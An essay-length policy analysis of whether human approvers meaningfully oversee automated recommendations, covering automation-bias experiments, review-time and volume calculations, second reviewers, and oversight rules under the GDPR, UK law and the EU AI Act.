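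Some experiments have therefore used delay to make people think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, so that people could form their own view first. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help and reported how much they trusted it. Among those whose trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the advice, with a request to consider it carefully, reduced overreliance. Among those whose trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice saying that the AI was "thinking" did not improve decisions.

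### Would a fixed minimum time help?

The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a minimum time for military decisions. Its paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. The rule would cover non-urgent attacks on people, vehicles and ships. Commanders could waive it, and defences against incoming rockets and shells would be exempt.

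Viteznik bases the figure partly on studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where identification was much less effective when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

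Neither body of research closely matches the approval of a target. A driver has to take in a road in plain view, whereas an approver may have to open a file and compare sources. A ten-second delay in position data harms identification because the data are out of date, but this doesn't mean that ten seconds is too long to think about a stationary target.

The five-second floor would also let ten people on eight-hour shifts approve 57,600 recommendations a day. A list of 37,000 would take them about 51 hours of combined work. The officer who took 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male would have spent four times the minimum. The proposed rule does not guarantee five seconds of attention to each recommendation, because if 20 appeared together, an operator could wait five seconds and approve them all.

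A minimum review time would at least prevent the most cursory approvals, such as when doctors signed 50 insurance denials in ten seconds. Viteznik presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders could raise, and does not claim that it would have prevented the accident in the 2003 Iraq war in which an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The Patriot's operator had less than ten seconds to act. An organisation could wrongly treat compliance with such a low minimum as proof that someone reviewed the case.

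Medicine has more experience with minimum times. During a colonoscopy, doctors inspect the bowel as they withdraw a camera from it. American guidance long recommended that this take at least six minutes on average, and raised the figure to eight in 2024. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, analysed 31,780 procedures in Israel. They calculated each doctor's average inspection time only from examinations where the doctor found nothing, to exclude time spent removing growths. For each extra minute of average inspection time, doctors found adenomas, a common type of polyp, in about 1.5 more patients per 100. The gains tapered off after about seven minutes.

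A randomised trial that Khader and colleagues cite suggests that extra inspection time itself helps, whether or not slower doctors are also more careful. Doctors found adenomas in 36.6% of patients when they had to inspect for at least nine minutes, and in 27.1% when the minimum was six.

A rule imposed on a whole institution was less successful. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) followed 42 doctors whose institution asked them to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100% over 23,910 procedures, but the doctors did not find more polyps. Most examinations had already been long enough, which left less room for improvement. Some doctors may also have extended the examination without inspecting more carefully.

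Khader and colleagues found that doctors who took similar amounts of time differed widely in how often they found adenomas. Among the 44 who averaged six to eight minutes, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas ranged from 10.2% to 41.3%. Across all the doctors compared, inspection time accounted for only 19% of the variation in this share. Khader and colleagues call adequate time "necessary but not sufficient" and recommend combining a minimum time with training in technique.

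### When a few seconds are enough

A minimum review time for the final approver can also be unnecessary. If an analyst has spent 20 minutes checking a target against independent sources, a commander may need only seconds to confirm that the analyst approved it and that no new warning has arrived since. Making the commander repeat the analysis would take time away from other cases.

Earlier work by a colleague does save experts time, though perhaps less than this argument implies. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* compared how long four radiologists in a British lung cancer screening trial took to read scans alone and alongside a trained radiographer. Three were significantly faster with the radiographer. The radiologist who saved the most time still averaged 8.6 minutes per scan, down from 12.4.

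A short final check also does little to raise the number of cases an organisation can handle properly, because the earlier review takes nearly all the time. Ten people who spend 20 minutes on each case can review 240 a day. If each case also needs a 20-second confirmation by someone on the team, they can complete 236. At 14,400 proposals a day, the 20-minute reviews alone would require 600 people. An organisation that defends a 20-second approval by pointing to earlier work should therefore be able to say who did that work and how many hours they spent on it.

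Two stages of review can also weaken each other. An analyst who expects the commander to catch mistakes may check less, and the commander may approve quickly because the analyst has already looked. The commander's quick approval is safe only if the earlier reviewers had enough time and could send a case back.

### Setting the volume to fit the review

More time does not help an approver who has nothing useful to examine, such as one who can only compare a file with the software's own list of signs. If 10% of proposals are wrong and the available evidence can expose only half of them, the detection rate cannot exceed 50% and the residual error rate stays above 5%, however long the review lasts.

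Well-organised evidence can make a review both faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check requests for court judgments in debt cases where the defendant has not responded. When the software cited the relevant evidence, reviewers worked 24% to 34% faster and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

Approvers need time to open the evidence, compare it with a source that the software did not use, reach a decision and stop the action before it takes effect. An organisation can measure how long these steps take on realistic cases, including difficult ones, and then calculate how many proposals it can accept:

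maximum proposals = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer × target load / required review time

If a proper review takes 20 minutes and managers keep the load at 80% of capacity to prevent long queues, ten people on eight-hour shifts can review 192 proposals a day. If the software produces more, the organisation can hire reviewers or have the software make fewer proposals. It can also let the software decide some cases alone, but it should not describe those cases as human-reviewed.

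Limiting how many decisions a person reviews is better than setting a minimum time for each one, because it removes the pressure to hurry and does not reward reviewers for waiting. But it cannot make them attentive or give them better evidence.

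## Information: what the approver must see and be able to judge

To judge a proposal, an approver needs to see the evidence behind it and know how often the system is wrong. They also need some evidence that did not come from the system, and the competence to use all of this. An organisation that meets only three of these needs may leave its approvers unable to find an error.

### One target file

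Suppose software nominates a man as a fighter and gives the approver his name, photograph, location and a score of 90 out of 100. The approver can confirm that the score is above the threshold and that the photograph shows an adult man, but every man on the list would pass both checks, so they cannot separate fighters from civilians. Whether the approver approves every file or refuses some at random, the residual error rate is the same as it would be with no approver. Refusing the lowest scores might reduce it, but this only raises the threshold, which the software could do without a person.

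Suppose the file also contains the evidence behind the score, including an intercepted call in which the man promises to deliver some parts. An approver who listens to the call may realise that the parts are for a water pump. An approver who does not speak the language must rely on a translation, and one who does not know the area may not recognise the name of the pumping station.

If the error lies in the proxy features, the approver needs a source the software has not used, such as the water company's payroll. Checking the payroll adds little if the software already used it to calculate the score.

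Error rates help the approver decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people with this score are civilians. A check of outside records raises doubts that the person is a fighter in 60 of those cases, and in 45 of the 900 cases where the person is one, since some fighters have civilian jobs. The chance that a person is a civilian is therefore about 57% when the check raises a doubt and about 4.5% when it doesn't. An approver who does not know these rates could easily treat a clean check as proof that the person is a fighter.

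People tend to misjudge how often a system is right. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Approvers can also lack the training to interpret a system's scores. The EDPS reports that this was true of many police and judges in the Basque Country, who use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence between partners.

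### How often people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group got most of these cases wrong. The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, so a lack of evidence does not explain their errors. However, the suggestions were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

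Military decisions have received less study. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the suggestion to either an AI or a human analyst and made it right or wrong at random.

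Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching varied with their background in AI, an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If that is right, a short introduction to AI could make approvers trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. Half the suggestions were correct, so these figures include switches to the right answer and don't measure how often the advice misled people.

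In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI suggestion was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

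This is encouraging because it suggests that trained people can use information about a system's reliability, but it does not show that the cadets' training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers with more AI experience than the public, and they took the survey three years later. About 45% of trials in both groups were also coded as rejections of correct advice, but that number is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice.

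Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice. An approver who sees only a score can never verify the advice either. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

An approver who cannot tell whether a proposal is right should be willing to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this willingness in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time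 without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, those with access to the AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically, as it does for an approver. This suggests that an organisation should not rely on approvers to notice when their evidence is insufficient, although film trivia is very different from a target file and these participants had no better source to consult. The organisation could instead require approvers to name the evidence that supports each approval.

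Even trained professionals can be misled by a machine they are free to ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average score was 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors and 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

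These laboratory figures may not carry over directly to ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that the doctors had adopted the AI's assessments. The trial could not have measured a detection rate, but its result is a reason not to assume that every professional copies the AI's suggestions.

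The most useful experiments report how people respond to both right and wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's suggestions on 122 low-confidence questions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If adopting a suggestion counted as approving it, the detection rate would be 39% and the false refusal rate 23%. If one proposal in ten were wrong, approvers with these rates would refuse about five correct proposals for every wrong one they caught, and the error rate among approved proposals would still be about 8%, down only from 10%.

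### When explanations help

A natural remedy is to have the machine explain itself. Whether this works depends on what the explanation gives the approver to check.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a bare answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the bare-answer group. The list had no significant benefit.

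Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that explaining the AI's reasoning helps doctors find its errors. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw only the answer. The improvement with explanations may have come mostly from doctors accepting correct diagnoses more readily, and the answers that came with reasoning were also right slightly more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%). This is still a gain for a doctor, but it is not clear that the explanation helps an approver whose purpose is to stop errors.

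The ranked list did worse than nothing on this measure. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. A list of alternatives may give the impression that someone has already weighed them. The EDPS cites a 2021 study with a similar result, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

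Explanations have a better record when they direct the reviewer to the original evidence. The software in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* highlights the quotes and tables in the court filings that each recommendation is based on. Case files in the study averaged about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys have about four minutes for each. In an experiment with 66 law students, the software reduced errors by up to 62% on the legal requirements that take the most searching. A reviewer can check a claim about a date against the highlighted text in seconds, whereas a fluent account of the machine's reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

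But citations help the reviewer catch only errors that the cited documents reveal. In these debt cases, the plaintiff supplies all the filings. If the debtor has already paid but the plaintiff's records omit the payment, the software can cite every line correctly and the reviewer will still approve a wrong judgment.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An approver can also form an opinion before seeing the machine's proposal. This makes their judgment more independent, but the evidence on whether it improves the final decision is mixed.

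In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult an AI either before or after giving their own diagnosis. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that decided first.

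The AI was usually right in this trial, scoring 87% to 90% on its own, so doctors had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. Deciding first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial was not designed to measure the benefit in those cases. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also notes that people usually give others' advice too little weight relative to their own first opinion, and its experiment with AI advice found a pattern consistent with this. An approver who decides first may therefore catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its correct proposals.

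Writing a full diagnosis or target assessment from scratch takes a long time. A faster method is to ask the approver a narrower question first, such as what a building is used for, and only then show the proposal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* provides some support for this method. In that study, people who answered parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same overreliance.

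### Independent evidence and a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer is a common response to missed errors, and the AI Act requires one for some biometric identifications. How much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of wrong proposals, and that a refusal by either is enough to stop one. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed. Together they catch:

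0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84, or 84%

If both miss exactly the same errors, the pair still catches 60%. Most pairs fall in between. If the second reviewer finds only 30% of the errors the first missed, for instance, the pair catches 72%.

Reviewers lose independence when they rely on the same evidence, such as the outdated map in the Belgrade case, an AI summary that leaves out the important document, or two intelligence reports from a single informant. An organisation can make the second review more independent by hiding the first verdict and giving the second reviewer a different source.

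Replacing the second person with an AI does not guarantee independence. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before it considered the doctor's answer. When doctors submitted their answers along with the case, the transcripts suggested that those answers had influenced the AI anyway. Withholding the doctor's answer until the AI had finished its analysis would be more reliable.

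False refusals also add up. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of correct proposals and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly refuses 9.75%. Requiring both reviewers to refuse before a proposal is stopped would lower that rate, but the pair would then catch only 36% of the errors.

### When an approver makes outcomes worse

The case against human approval is strongest when the machine is more accurate than the person. Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, and the approver detects 50% of the wrong proposals and refuses 5% of the correct ones. Both rates would be respectable in many of the experiments above. The table shows the results for 10,000 proposals.

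| | Wrong proposals | Correct proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Refused | 50 | 495 |
| Approved | 50 | 9,405 |

The approver catches half of the wrong proposals but refuses about ten correct ones for each wrong one caught. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 545. If 10% of proposals were wrong, the same approver would refuse 500 wrong proposals and 450 correct ones.

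This is a practical problem in medicine, where rejecting a correct diagnosis can be as harmful as accepting a wrong one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors with and without access to an AI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76% with the AI and 74% without it, while the AI alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. It also mentions evidence that doctors can lose skill at tasks they hand to AI, which would lower their detection rate over time.

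Written cases favour the machine, because someone has already chosen the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic may notice that a patient is confused about which pills they take. Such information can make a person useful even if they are less accurate than the machine, as long as they overrule it only when they have relevant information that it lacks. However, people often misjudge when this is the case.

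Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, review does more good than harm if a wrong approval is more than 9.9 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, leaving aside the reviewer's time. A mistaken strike on an apartment block easily passes that threshold if the alternative is a short delay in attacking a fixed target. But refusing to intercept an incoming missile could kill as many people as a mistaken launch. When an insurer's reviewer decides whether to approve the denial of a claim, a wrong refusal may mean paying for one inexpensive test, while a wrong approval could leave a patient with a bill they cannot afford.

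The result of a refusal also matters. An approver who can only stop a strike cannot cause one by mistake, but other kinds of override can do direct harm. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing defendants before trial, which leaves more people in jail. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

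An organisation can lose fewer correct proposals by treating a refusal as a request for a closer look. In the example, the 545 refused proposals would go to a second, more careful reviewer with new evidence. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 182 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to review all 10,000 proposals this way. Many of the 495 correct proposals among those refused could then go ahead after a delay, but the 50 wrong ones that the first approver accepted would still go ahead.

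### Can an oversight rule legitimise a flawed system?

Green examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rested on little evidence that people can provide it. Those specifying "meaningful" oversight generally call for reviewers who can override the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that people often override badly, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that automation bias persists even after training.

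Green also warns that these rules create a false sense of security. An agency can answer concerns about an inaccurate algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they received a list of concerns about the tool and kept their discretion. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case its use requires a better safeguard than a list of warnings.

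According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes. Some of its recommendations were unsafe, and many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) acknowledge in *Better together?* that overseers may rely too much on AI or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it. They still prefer human oversight as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without the oversight rule. If an agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a weak approver may prevent some harm. But if the agency can adopt the algorithm only because it has promised human review, a weak approver may leave people worse off than under the old procedure.

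Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit that justification to public review. Green says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that is too inaccurate to trust without frequent overrides. Results vary widely across the newer experiments, which strengthens the case for testing each arrangement. Even Green mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

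Public review is harder for military systems, because publishing how often approvers miss a false target could help an enemy exploit that weakness. A parliamentary committee or an independent testing office could review the results in secret instead. This would lose much of the public scrutiny that Green wants, but would still stop an army from treating an untested approver as a safeguard.

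## Authority: whether the approver can refuse and can fairly be held responsible

An approver who finds an error must be able to stop it. Polish job-centre advisers could formally override an algorithm, but their handbook warned that the system recorded every change they made. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors, according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP). Advisers had less to fear from leaving a wrong category in place, because there was no change for the system to record.

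### Formal and practical power to refuse

An approver has formal power to refuse if the rules allow it, but has practical power only if refusing carries no penalty, no quota depends on approving, the approver has time to seek more evidence, and a refusal takes effect.

The AP wants reviewers to be free to go against an algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but it also says that incorrect decisions should have consequences. These aims are compatible if honest mistakes lead to feedback or training and managers discipline people only for carelessness. Reviewers also have to believe that they won't be punished for honest mistakes, and one reprimand that colleagues hear about can undo a written promise. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked that reviewers be "confident that they will not be penalised", in a passage quoted in Data Protection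 Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

Quotas limit refusals directly. Suppose software sends an office 110 proposals a day, 20 of them wrong, and managers expect 100 approvals. Staff can refuse at most ten, so they can stop no more than half of the wrong proposals, however well they check. A quota can also be set without a number. The AP imagines an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. If the software proposes denials, this amounts to telling reviewers to approve them.

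An approver who can only accept or refuse has to guess in doubtful cases. It is often better to hold the proposal while someone checks. For example, a fraud detection system may flag a person whose address field is empty, and a phone call may reveal that the address is confidential for the person's protection. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack likewise depends on someone being able to pause it. If a proposal takes effect when a timer runs out, the approver is only monitoring the process with a veto, and the proposal goes ahead even if they are still unsure.

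An approver's refusal can also have no effect. In another of the AP's examples, a manager receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has no instructions for changing anything in the system. A supervisor may also reverse a refusal, or the software may send the proposal to other approvers until one accepts it. If three approvers each independently catch 60% of wrong proposals, and one acceptance is enough, together they stop only about 22%.

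### An approver who must justify every refusal

An approver may be free to refuse any proposal but have to justify each refusal in writing, while approving takes only a click. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist for human oversight, warns that this imbalance can quietly turn a decision-support tool into the real decision-maker.

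In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, an approver who reviews 100 proposals at four minutes each has 80 minutes left to justify refusals. If ten proposals are wrong and the approver has a detection rate of 80% and a false refusal rate of 10%, the approver would refuse 17 proposals, eight of them wrong and nine correct. At 20 minutes per justification, those refusals would take 340 minutes, but only four fit into the 80 available. Even if all four were of wrong proposals, the detection rate would fall to 40%. If they had the same mix as the 17, it would fall to about 19%, and the residual error rate would rise from 2.4% to about 8.5%.

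The approver's reasons may also be hard to put into words. The AP describes an interviewer who senses that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, while software that has analysed the cover letter gives the candidate a nine. The interviewer may be right, but the number is easier to defend. If approvers have to justify refusals but not approvals, they will tend to drop objections they cannot express.

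There are good reasons to ask for a justification, however. Some overrides do direct harm, such as jailing a defendant whom the software would release. A justification makes it harder for a reviewer to hide prejudice behind an override, and it helps engineers find faults in the software. An organisation can keep these benefits by asking for a short reason for every decision. At 30 seconds each, 100 reasons take 50 minutes and fit into the shift. The organisation can also let a refusal take effect at once and collect the full explanation later, in time set aside for it.

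The approver in this example therefore has formal authority to refuse, but may have little in practice. This depends on how long it takes to justify a refusal, whether the schedule allows time for it, and whether managers use the justification to learn about the system or to discourage further refusals.

### Article 22 and "solely automated" decisions

Data protection law has to make a similar distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a typical example. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it.

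The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An organisation can avoid these conditions by having a person take part in the decision, which gives it a reason to add one who does nothing. Official EU guidelines, which the AP quotes, state that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". According to Binns and Gallo's summary in *Automated Decision Making*, a post for the ICO, European and British regulators expect reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and to consider all the available data as well as additional factors.

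Reviewers also need competence, because authority is useless to someone who cannot tell when to use it. The AP adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide whether other information is relevant. A reviewer who sees an enormous sum flagged as fraud should be able to recognise that a misplaced comma produced the figure, and act on it.

According to the ICO's 2019 post, as quoted by Data Protection Report, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. This puts some of the burden of proof on the organisation. Routine agreement alone does not prove a failure, since the system may be right. But an organisation that keeps no evidence of its reviewers' work cannot tell whether they assessed the outputs or simply approved them.

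The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments to EU digital law. An early draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### When a score is itself the decision

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the human approver and the scoring system belonged to different companies. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

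The CJEU disagreed and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

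The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring to the applicant. The bank would have to explain the scoring but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. If banks often lent to people with low scores, the same number would presumably be only information. The ruling did not depend on whether bank staff were formally free to lend despite a low score. A European insurer whose doctors signed batches of denials without reading them, as Cigna's reportedly did, would find it hard to argue that a person had made the decision.

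But the court did not say how often people must depart from a score before it stops being decisive. Any fixed figure would create problems, because if 99% of a system's proposals are correct, a careful reviewer will also agree with nearly all of them. The court asked what determined the outcome, so it did not need to establish whether the scores were wrong. But meaningful oversight depends on what happens to the wrong proposals, and the overall rate of agreement does not measure that.

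### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

The same Act makes automation easier. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes how the law changed on 5 February 2026 from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Firms now have less reason to pretend that a person decided, because admitting to automation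 no longer makes most decisions unlawful. However, people get human review only if they ask for it, and some will not know to ask.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, from human intervention, which is a review afterwards. A firm therefore cannot make a decision less automated by offering appeals.

Under the regulator's draft guidance from March, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a suitably trained person should review the decision in time to affect it, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Building the system does not count as involvement either, because a designer cannot alter a particular outcome. Britain's 2022 military AI policy is more lenient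 on this point because it accepts limits that people set in advance.

Ministers can override such guidance. With Parliament's approval, they can make regulations declaring whether human involvement in a certain kind of case is meaningful. They could use this power to exclude approvals that take a second, but also to accept a process in which nobody has practical power to refuse.

The test for intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An approver whom managers punish for every refusal still has that opportunity, because this test is largely about formal power. Under the general test, one can ask whether the approver could use the opportunity.

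### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or both.

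People assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Article sets no minimum review time.

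A provider can supply a working override button but cannot stop a manager from punishing the person who presses it. Article 26 covers part of this problem by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as DLA Piper explains. An approver who fears dismissal for refusing arguably lacks both authority and support, but the Act leaves that for regulators and courts to decide.

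Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore stop the deployer from acting on a wrong match by refusing to confirm it. "Separately" suggests that the second person should not just endorse the first one's answer, but the same photograph could still mislead them both.

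The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a general exemption would remove the second check where a mistake can do the most damage, though some flexibility may be justified when police are looking for a missing child. The AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of these requirements apply to an army's target list.

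### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 does not yet apply. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
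| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

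The rules for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A company could put a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 indefinitely if it never changed the design significantly. A benefits office could use an older system outside Article 14 until August 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, but only to decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved.

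### Tracking and tracing

These laws define when a person has taken part in a decision, but not when that person deserves blame for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) connect the two questions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which proposes two conditions for control.

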